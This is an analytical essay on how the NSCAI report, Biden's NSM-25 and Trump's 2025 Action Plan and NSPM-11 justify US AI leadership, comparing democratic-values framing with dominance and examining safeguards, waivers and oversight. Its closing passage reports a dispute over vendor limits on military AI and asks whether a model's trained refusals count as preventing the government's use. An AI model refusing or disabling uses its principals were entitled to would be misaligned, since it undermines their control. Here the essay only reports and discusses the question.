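# Democratic values and dominance in the US government's case for AI leadership

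## The 2021 commission and the case for democratic leadership in AI

Since 2021 the United States government has argued that the country should lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but its reasons have changed, as four documents show. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. President Biden issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024, which also set limits on the government's own use of AI. President Trump published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in June 2026 he replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11. In these documents, "leadership" means both a technical lead over other countries and the most influence over the standards and norms by which the world uses AI.

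A document's framing is the set of reasons and comparisons it uses to present a policy, as distinct from what the policy orders. A government can present the same subsidy for chip factories as a defense of democracy, a source of jobs or a way to stay militarily superior. The framing affects which criticisms the government has to answer. Officials who justify a lead in AI by pointing to civil liberties, rather than national strength, invite questions about how well they respect civil liberties themselves.

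Legitimacy is the right to hold and use power, as distinct from the ability to do so. A police force may be able to search any house in a city but have the right to search only those for which it holds a warrant. With AI, this distinction separates two claims that political speeches often combine: that an American lead protects democracy, and that American AI power is acceptable only if democratic limits bind it. The first is a prediction, and it could come true even if Washington spied unlawfully on its own citizens, provided its rivals would have done worse. The second is a condition on how the government behaves, and it would apply just as much if the United States were in tenth place.

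The documents also differ in force. The NSCAI could only advise. Its statutory duties were to carry out a review and report its findings and recommendations, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A presidential memorandum directs federal agencies until a president withdraws it. An action plan recommends steps that agencies or Congress must still take up. A promise about democratic values therefore commits a government to very little in an advisory report, and to rather more in a presidential memorandum.

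### The commission and its members

Congress created the NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It asked the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense needs, so whether to advance it was hardly in question. Ethical concerns were among the subjects for review, along with competitiveness, investment and military risk. In the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the commissioners wrote that they had worked in a bipartisan fashion and reached consensus.

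The secretaries of defense and commerce and the leaders of six congressional committees appointed the commission's fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. A membership list published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, also includes Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Most of the others came from research institutes, universities and government. The member closest to civil society was Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation.

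Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell computing services to governments, and they stood to gain from a report that urged more public spending on AI. Their interest does not make the commission's argument wrong, and the commission would have found it hard to assess the technology in 2019 without people from the companies building it. Its membership still matters because it proposed to speak for democratic values, and the people who would live under AI surveillance had few obvious representatives on it.

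### From neutral technology to a coalition of democracies

The commission explained its reasoning in the report's introduction. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published that January, already contained the passage on values, and the commissioners kept it almost unchanged.

The commissioners began from the premise that a technology's political character comes from the people who design and use it and the laws that govern them, not from the technology itself. They predicted that most or all governments would soon have AI tools for surveillance and analysis, so states would differ less in the quality of their tools than in why they used them and under what rules. They expected authoritarian governments to use the tools to censor, track people and stifle dissent, and their main example was China's surveillance of its Uyghur minority.

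The commission then argued that only the United States and China had the money, talent and companies to lead the world in AI, and that China could move ahead within a decade. The commissioners acknowledged that the leading indexes still ranked the United States first. But they worried about the trend and about a feedback loop in digital markets, in which a platform with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts more users. If Chinese firms won the competition for users abroad, they warned, Beijing could collect foreigners' data and extend parts of its domestic system of control. They concluded that the United States had to lead a coalition of democracies and offer other countries an alternative to Chinese technology.

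This argument has a weakness, because if nearly every government will have the tools anyway, better tools cannot settle whether people live freely. The commission answered that the country whose firms build the networks and platforms gains leverage over those who depend on them. That is reasonable, but protecting democracy then depends on how much an American supplier can really influence a foreign government's conduct. The commissioners themselves wrote that Washington has limited ability to shape how other states govern.

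The commissioners also reported that over half of the world's advanced democracies already used AI surveillance systems, drawing on a 2019 study by the political scientist Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They thought such systems could have legitimate purposes and be compatible with the rule of law, but warned that in states where the rule of law was already weakening, the same tools could speed its decline. They wrote that the United States had to do more than state its opposition to authoritarian uses of AI. It had to show how a democracy could use AI for security while upholding liberal values. Schmidt and Work similarly called the AI competition "a values competition" in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* and cautioned against assuming that technology would favor democracy.

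The commission's second claim, that limits must bind American power, follows from its opening premise. If rules of use are what separate a democracy's AI from an autocracy's, then an American lead is worth having on democratic grounds only as long as American rules are better.

The commission had another argument for leadership, however, and this one came with no such condition. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* the commissioners described technological predominance as the backbone of American economic and military power, and said it was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. A country could reason this way whatever its form of government. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) led with this side of the report, and so did its critics on the left: according to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends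 Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the commission had bolstered a belief, common to senior Democrats and Republicans, in a long struggle with China for global supremacy. (Whether the two countries are really in a race is a separate dispute.)

### What was meant to make the values real

The eighth of the report's sixteen chapters deals with the government's own conduct. In NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commissioners wrote that any new power for the state needs "wise restraints to make that power legitimate in the eyes of its citizens." Legitimacy in the eyes of citizens is closer to public acceptance than to rightful standing. The two can differ, since a secret program may meet no objection simply because nobody knows about it. The commission's motive was partly practical. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021),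 pointed to the commissioners' worry that public distrust would hinder the use of AI for intelligence, homeland security and policing.

The commission asked Congress to require AI Risk Assessment Reports and AI Impact Assessments for each new qualifying system that involves "U.S. persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) and for each major update. If Congress did not act, the president should. Under the proposals, each national security agency would reduce the risks to privacy and civil rights, document the risks it decided to accept, and name an office to review systems before deployment. In its January draft, the commission had also called for independent testing centers, with compulsory tests for high-stakes systems.

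The commission wanted people wronged by an AI system to have a route to redress. An error might deny someone a visa, put a traveler on a no-fly list or lead to an arrest. The commission proposed that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security check whether such people could learn that AI had played a part and could contest the result, and that the Justice Department issue guidance on AI and due process. It also wanted a task force to look for gaps in the law and a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs.

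These protections are all procedural. They would require an agency to explain what it was doing, and some would let outsiders examine it, but none would forbid a particular use of AI. An agency could document a serious risk, accept it, and go ahead. The commissioners said they would not try to draw all the lines between permissible and impermissible uses, and they insisted that agencies keep the ability to develop and use AI for national security. The protections also centered on U.S. persons, so a foreigner under American surveillance would get little from them, although the case for American leadership was partly about the freedom of people abroad.

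For the world outside, the commission proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies and partners, which it described in NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*. The members would coordinate in seven areas:

- technical standards and norms that support democratic values
- joint research on AI and digital infrastructure
- the promotion of democracy and human rights, including work against censorship and illiberal surveillance
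- data-sharing among allies
- the protection of innovation, through tools such as export controls and investment screening
- the training and exchange of skilled workers
- an International Digital Democracy Initiative

The last item was the most concrete link between an American lead in AI and freedom in other countries. Under it, the allies would align their foreign aid and pay for poorer countries to adopt AI and networks that met standards of openness, privacy, security and reliability, so that a government that needed a telecommunications system could buy one that was not Chinese. The commission warned that the wider plan would need large, dedicated appropriations. In describing the authoritarian challenge, it listed the threat to the market share of American and Western technology firms first, ahead of repression and democratic backsliding.

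By contrast, the microelectronics chapter of NSCAI's *The Final Report* says the United States must "stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" in chips, where a generation is one step in the succession of more advanced manufacturing processes. The commissioners mainly had China in mind. They had reason to worry about supply, and their draft cited a Defense Department estimate that only 8% of semiconductor fabrication would take place in the United States by 2022, down from 40% in the 1990s. But a two-generation gap is a measure of relative power, and a country can widen it by holding others back as well as by moving faster itself. The United States could also meet the target without publishing any impact assessments, and the commission set no numerical target for safeguards.

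### The critics and the drafts

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that advises governments and was then part of the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston, criticized the commission twice, both times before the final report existed. Its first comment came in the autumn of 2020, when the commissioners voted on an interim report and some 80 recommendations. In *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, the center's director, Marc Rotenberg, observed that "privacy," "fairness" and "transparency" appeared frequently in the 263 pages of draft recommendations, but that no specific recommendation put them into practice.

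That objection was fair to the 2020 text, but it does not apply to the final one. By January 2021, the draft of Chapter 8 already included the pre-deployment reviews, the testing centers and the measures on redress. In that draft, the commission asked only the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for public civil rights reports. The final recommendation also covered the intelligence agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). The timing is consistent with criticism having had some effect, but does not prove it.

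Rotenberg's second comment was a letter that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021) sent on February 26, three days before the final vote. He and his co-signatory, Tuan Nguyen, praised the January draft's frequent references to democratic values and supported the International Digital Democracy Initiative, but they objected to what the commissioners had left out. They wrote that the United States was the only democratic nation with neither a comprehensive federal privacy law nor a data protection agency. The draft contained no prohibition on face surveillance at home, although the commission condemned China's use of it. The commissioners had also declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, and they had not checked whether the United States was carrying out the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which it had already endorsed.

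Most of these objections still applied to the final report. The draft had mentioned federal data privacy standards only in a footnote, as one example of what the proposed task force might study. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), published the day after the vote, welcomed the assessments, an independent auditor and the larger role for the oversight board. Its list of safeguards includes no general privacy law, and it faulted the commission for proposing no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact and for not endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons. The commission could reply that fixed prohibitions soon become outdated when a technology changes this quickly. EPIC argued that this speed made binding limits necessary now, because AI would otherwise develop too fast for any later attempt to regulate it.

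### The lawsuit over the commission's secrecy

By then, EPIC's lawsuit against the commission had lasted more than a year. In its first year, the NSCAI met in private, received more than 100 briefings, and published few details. EPIC asked for records and access to the meetings, got neither, and sued in September 2019.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center won two rulings against the commission in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In December 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden held that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. The act covers any "establishment in the executive branch," and Congress had used almost exactly those words when it created the commission. The government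 then argued that a body subject to this act could not also be an advisory committee required to meet in public. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020 and ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

According to EPIC, one internal report in the records described the consequences of China's AI surveillance as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. That report did not state the commission's position, and in the final report the members condemned Chinese surveillance without reservation. Still, citizens would want to see such a document before accepting a government's assurances about its own restraint.

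In their preface, the commissioners called transparency one of their two guiding principles. They cited five public plenary sessions, more than 2,500 pages of released material and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. The figures are creditable, but the preface omits an outside group's lawsuit under two open-government statutes, which did much to bring about that openness. Chapter 8 of the commission's report proposed far fewer agency duties that citizens could enforce in court, and even those required Congress or the president to act first.

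According to the preface, Congress had already adopted "a number of" the commission's recommendations in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and the executive branch had taken up others. The preface does not list them. Because the act came before the final report, the recommendations Congress adopted must have come from the commission's earlier work, so they are not evidence that it accepted Chapter 8 or the coalition in their final form. The commissioners planned to spend their remaining months getting the rest adopted. Their mandate ended in October 2021, and the commission disbanded.

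## The October 2024 memorandum and its limits on government use of AI

President Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, three years after the commission disbanded, and this time the safeguards were orders to federal agencies. His budget office had issued general rules for AI in government that March, but they did not cover national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for defense and intelligence. NSM-25 did cover them. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) reports that it gave agencies more than 80 compulsory assignments.

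### Three objectives

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three objectives. The United States would lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The government would use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards. It would also work with allies and partners on an international framework for governing the technology.

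Biden predicted that an American lead in AI would protect democracy, and he also placed a democratic condition on American power. In section 1(f), he warned that ceding the country's technological edge would harm American security and "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide." In section 2(b), he wrote that any use of AI must respect democratic values, which he listed as transparency, human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) stated more bluntly that agencies must use AI for national security "only in ways that align with democratic values."

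The memorandum contains little argument for the prediction. Biden wrote that American leadership helps like-minded countries and organizations to reduce the risks of AI and prevent the unchecked spread of "digital authoritarianism," but he did not explain how. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, came closer to an explanation in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said China was building digital infrastructure that could enable mass surveillance and censorship and leave other countries open to coercion. He said the United States therefore had to offer those countries something more attractive before they became too dependent on that infrastructure to turn back. His argument is much the same as the commission's and leaves the same doubt about how much influence a supplier has.

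In section 2(c), Biden wrote that the United States should measure its success by the "preeminence" of its technology and also by its leadership in developing global norms and taking part in institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values. The country would have to meet both standards to succeed. Biden did not say how to measure leadership in norms, or which goal should take priority if they conflicted.

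Much of the memorandum pursues advantage for its own sake. Biden made it a national security priority to let noncitizens with advanced AI skills work in the United States, and he told three departments to use all available legal authorities to attract people who would make the country more competitive. He wrote that to stay ahead, the country had to keep developing the world's most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities. He also ordered the intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain, and told the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other trade secrets. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explained the concern about espionage in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.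 It would make little sense, they wrote, to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on advanced models that China could steal cheaply.

These policies would suit a government with no interest in civil liberties. Just Security (2024), a website on law and security policy, collected experts' reactions to the memorandum. One of the experts, the editor Justin Hendrix, counted sixteen uses of the phrase "democratic values" in the document. He thought these appeals to principle could make a reader forget that its purpose was to build AI into the country's military, intelligence and law enforcement work. The phrase does little by itself to restrain an agency, so the condition depends on the specific limits Biden imposed.

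### The international strategy

Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. It was to draw on measures that the United States already supported, including a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies had issued for AI developers, a United Nations resolution, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed. Unlike the commission's coalition of democracies, this effort could include China to some extent, since China had co-sponsored the UN resolution. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

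The experts in Just Security criticized the strategy for different reasons. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, objected that the initiatives Biden cited were not binding and wanted the United States to lead the way to treaties on military AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security thought that Washington already talked too much about norms and did too little to help poorer countries build their own AI industries. He wrote that China was offering them skills and infrastructure and could gain more say over standards as a result. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Sullivan's promise to "win the competition for the 21st century" would help persuade China or anyone else to cooperate. In any case, the State Department's deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

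### The limits on agencies

In section 4.2, Biden required agencies to use AI in ways consistent with American law, democratic values and international law, and to manage nine kinds of risk, including privacy harms, discrimination and poor performance. The White House set out the detailed rules in a companion document released the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The rules bound the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system. They did not bind private companies, whose participation in the government's safety testing of new models was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) called for mandatory requirements instead.

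Under the Framework, agencies must not use AI in any way that violates domestic or international law. They also must not use it with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression, association and assembly
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion
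- detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who consent
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate casualties and collateral damage before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
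- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification, including asylum or entry to the country
- distribute intelligence reports that rest solely on AI outputs without a sufficient warning to readers
- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Biden went further than the commission by banning particular uses of AI. In a July letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil society groups had asked for outright bans on the most dangerous uses, and Biden partly met that request. Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies could not waive the bans. But several are narrow. Two cover only "unlawful" conduct, which was already illegal, and the rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports set conditions for using AI rather than prohibiting it. An AI system could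 still recommend denying an asylum claim, as long as an official made the final decision.

The White House permitted a larger group of uses but classed them as "high-impact," meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights or safety. It told agencies to presume that AI was high-impact if it influenced certain activities, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, labeling someone a suspected terrorist or determining a person's immigration status. These activities also included work on dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Autonomous weapons came under a separate Defense Department directive.

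For high-impact uses, agencies had to follow minimum practices. They had to write an assessment of the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data, test the system in realistic conditions, and look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias. They also had to train operators, guard against overreliance on the system, keep humans accountable for decisions, and monitor the system once it was in use. Every year, they had to send the national security adviser an inventory of their high-impact uses.

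Each agency needed a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior officials, including those responsible for privacy and civil liberties. The chief AI officer had the awkward job of promoting AI's benefits and removing barriers to its use within the agency while also enforcing the limits on it and deciding when to waive some of them.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use an AI system to score people in the United States for possible links to terrorism, based on their travel records, phone contacts and social media posts. Analysts would review the highest scorers and choose some for surveillance.

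The agency would first check the list of bans. It could not target people solely because they had attended protests, but the system also uses travel records and phone contacts, so the ban might not apply. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center both criticized the word "solely" in Just Security. Agencies can usually point to another reason for their interest in a person, and Toomey wrote that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar restrictions this way.

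The system would probably count as high-impact because it would help label people as suspected terrorists in ways that could affect their liberty. The agency itself would decide whether it did, and would then have to assess and test the system. Testing could matter because even an accurate system can flag many innocent people. If the agency scored one million people, of whom 100 were real threats, and the system classified 99% of each group correctly, it would flag 99 real threats and 9,999 innocent people. Under the Framework, the agency should not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, but the White House set no maximum error rate and left the weighing to the agency. A reviewer not directly involved in developing the system, possibly the agency's own chief AI officer, would evaluate it "to the extent practicable."

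The chief AI officer could waive the test for bias for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the test threatened to delay an urgent operation. The officer would have to consult the agency's civil liberties staff or other relevant officials and find in writing that the test would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer could also waive a safeguard that would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency's leaders would be told of the waiver immediately, and the department head and national security adviser would be told within three days. No court, legislator or outside body would have to approve it.

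The public would learn very little about this. The inventory would go to the national security adviser, with no requirement to publish it. The intelligence agencies would publish how many waivers they had granted and how many were still active. Civil liberties officers would have to explain each waiver in an annual report, but they could leave out details to protect intelligence sources and methods. The public might therefore learn that a dozen waivers were in force but not that the scoring system existed.

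The people with high scores would have no right to be told. The Framework provides for notice only to federal personnel and people with government job offers, when AI has informed a decision against them. They can also ask for a human review where practicable. Someone who lost a security clearance might therefore learn that AI had played a part, but someone under surveillance would not.

Even a person who found out could not sue the agency for breaking these rules. In section 8(c), Biden stated that the memorandum creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Presidents routinely include this clause in their directives, which are instructions to their subordinates. The person could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but would need evidence, and could not win merely by showing that the agency had skipped its bias test. EPIC had forced the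 commission to open its records because Congress had written the relevant duties into law.

### Self-policing, secrecy and the case for trust

Civil liberties groups objected less to the safeguards than to who would enforce them. Toomey welcomed the requirement to track risks and bias, but he thought the policy let national security agencies "continue policing themselves." Neither the memorandum nor the framework mentions the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the commission had wanted to strengthen. Patel added that internal watchdogs at the Department of Homeland Security had weak powers and little support from its leaders, and had consistently failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling and surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) made similar points about independent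 oversight and found that the rules on public reporting lacked detail.

Toomey also wrote that the memorandum did not address notice and redress for individuals. The Framework does suggest that oversight officials make sure their agency can investigate and redress complaints, including anonymous ones. This helps somewhat, but people who don't know a system exists rarely complain about it.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a terrorist who knew how the scoring worked could try to evade it. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* accepted that parts of such systems might need to stay secret, but argued that the administration favored secrecy far too heavily. Congress can oversee classified programs without making them public, but Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, noted that Biden had required reports to himself and his national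 security adviser and none to Congress.

By contrast, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, wrote that the US government should take care not to restrict its own agencies and American companies too much, because China would not observe American guardrails.

Sullivan argued that the Framework's rules would help the government adopt AI faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said at the National Defense University, explaining that officials who doubt that a system is safe and reliable will be slow to use it. He compared the Framework to early railroad safety standards, which had let trains run faster. Allen and Goldston added that government employees often avoid new technology for fear of breaking a rule they do not know about, and that a clear list of bans and procedures would reassure them.

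Sullivan's argument is a good one for testing, since an unreliable system is of little use to an analyst, but it is weaker for privacy. An intelligence agency could have complete confidence in an accurate surveillance tool that violated the rights of everyone it watched. The waivers also show that the administration expected safeguards to interfere with the mission sometimes, and it let an agency official put the mission first in those cases. Sullivan's argument did not address the complaint about self-policing, because the officials whose trust he wanted to win were mostly the systems' users.

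### Undoing it by signature

Biden made these rules on his own authority, and as Shaw explained, presidents can generally revoke, replace or change their predecessors' memoranda without asking Congress. They can also informally tell agencies to stop carrying one out. The Framework was even easier to change, since a committee of deputies on the National Security Council could amend it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, saw this as an advantage because the rules could keep up with the technology. But officials could also loosen them without a vote in Congress.

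Deeks had argued for a statute on high-risk national security AI, which a president could not have repealed alone. Biden's rules had no such protection, and he issued them less than two weeks before a presidential election. Agencies had until April 2025 to begin the minimum practices, and by then Donald Trump was president. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

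## Dominance as the stated aim, from the 2025 Action Plan to the 2026 memorandum

Within three days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it the new national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. The order has "leadership" in its title, but dominance is a stronger aim because it means a lead that no rival can challenge. The order does not mention democracy, human rights or privacy. It requires only that AI systems themselves be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and he now gave his aides 180 days to write an action plan. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for another sixteen months.

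Vice President JD Vance presented the change to other governments in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard," and warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master." The commission and Sullivan had also warned about dependence on China. But Vance also criticized democracies, complaining that the European Union's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation" and saying it was wrong for a government to keep adults from opinions it disliked. The commission had wanted America's allies to help fight censorship, but Vance accused some of them of practicing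 it. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he declined to sign the summit's final statement.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of risk-averse European regulation. Vance's best argument was that large companies often ask for safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That is a good reason to scrutinize rules for private companies, but it is irrelevant to whether an intelligence agency's use of AI needs limits.

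### How the largest ecosystem would set the standards

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, data centers, models, applications and the companies that build on them. If most countries build on American products, they will tend to adopt American standards and find it expensive to switch. The White House therefore wanted to remove regulations and build data centers and power plants quickly at home, and to get as much of the world as possible using American technology.

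The plan's main tool abroad is full-stack export, the sale of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards as a package. Groups of companies would propose packages to the Commerce Department, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. A country that wanted AI for its hospitals, for example, might buy the chips, the model and the medical software together, with American financing. The White House offered this to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and argued that these countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand.

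The alliance does not require its members to be democracies. Buyers would have to meet security requirements and standards approved by the United States, which would also press allies to adopt its export controls. For allies that sold adversaries what the United States was withholding, the White House recommended tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to some goods made abroad. An authoritarian government could join by buying American chips and keeping them from China. By contrast, the commission's International Digital Democracy Initiative would have helped poorer countries pay for technology that met standards of openness and privacy.

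The reasoning is strongest for technical standards, because a developer who has written software for one company's chips has a good reason to keep using them. It is weaker for political norms, since a police force can use American chips to track dissidents. Technical standards can still affect liberty, and the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An American lead could help prevent that, but only if Washington used its influence for that purpose, which a large market share does not guarantee.

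### From democratic values to American values

The plan still addressed values. The White House wrote that AI would shape how Americans learn, work and follow the news, so developers should build it with free speech in mind. It recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who ensure their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias." Trump signed an executive order on this the same month.

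The White House also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which it had published in 2023 to help organizations find and reduce the risks of AI. It wanted NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study advanced Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. A tester might ask a model about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and see whether it refused to answer or repeated the official account.

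Such tests are worthwhile because a popular model that repeats a government's propaganda could mislead many people. But the White House proposed no matching test of whether American models favor the US government. It relied on the purchasing rule, under which federal officials would have to judge what counts as objective. Companies that want contracts therefore have a reason to please those officials, which is awkward for a policy meant to protect free speech from government interference.

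The commission and Biden had used "democratic values" mainly to discuss what a government may do to people, such as watching them, profiling them or denying them entry to the country. In the Action Plan, "American values" mostly concern an AI system's answers to users. A facial recognition system could be free of ideological bias and still track protesters. The plan retains some of the older concerns and calls for privacy and civil liberties protections in scientific datasets. In a White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI." But neither the purchasing rule nor the changes at NIST would stop an agency from using AI that way.

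The White House took the same view of diplomacy. It supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but wrote that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules, or vague codes of conduct that advanced cultural agendas at odds with American values. It listed the G7, whose code for AI developers Biden had built on, among the bodies that had proposed AI rules. American diplomats were now to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence."

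The case for this approach is serious. Countries that want AI will buy it from someone, and an American offer with few political conditions may attract governments that would resent being told to respect human rights. Relying on American suppliers at least keeps a foreign government from depending on Chinese ones. The case for removing rules is less straightforward. The White House itself blamed the slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly on complex regulation and partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards." The second explanation is close to Sullivan's argument that clear rules help people use AI with confidence.

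### The 2026 memorandum beside Biden's

Trump extended this approach to military and intelligence work with NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026. He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and left the military dependent on single vendors, while competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* also accused NSM-25 of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates." The fact sheet says the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) had announced agreements with eight AI companies in May, while NSM-25 was still formally in force. Biden's memorandum had evidently not prevented the Pentagon from using several vendors, although the administration may no longer have been applying it strictly.

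| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead in safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and use it for national security with safeguards | Speed up adoption and secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" |
| Source of legitimacy | Respect for democratic values, including human rights and privacy | A chain of command that starts with the democratic process, and the Constitution |
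| Limits on use | A list of banned uses, and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses | No censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorized or unlawful surveillance; compliance with existing law |
| Who enforces them | Agency heads, chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders and agency heads |
| International norms | A strategy to promote them with allies and through international bodies | No strategy on norms, but one for working with allies against threats from foreign AI |

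In the memorandum, Trump called the US military one of the most trusted institutions in American life. He wrote that this trust rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. In this view, an AI system they use is under democratic control because they answer to superiors, up to the president, who answers to the voters.

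Civilian control of the military is a democratic principle, and it should apply to soldiers' use of AI. But a chain of command only determines who may give an order, so a president could still use it to have a political movement monitored. Elections are also a weak check on programs that voters never hear about. Trump did bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," and he required them to respect the Constitution and privacy law. The limit on surveillance mostly repeats existing law, as some of Biden's bans did.

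The memorandum's firmest new limits apply to companies. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from switching off a targeting system during a battle because its executives disapproved of the war. The words "prevent use of" could cover much more than remote shutdown. Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, and Trump did not explain whether such a refusal would count.

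Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Trump's memorandum lets agencies make exceptions to keep using such a company for up to a year, but they must report these to the president's advisers. Under Biden's rules, waivers instead let agencies use a system without one of the safeguards.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

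These rules followed a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. During contract negotiations in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk." *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) explained that this designation essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts.

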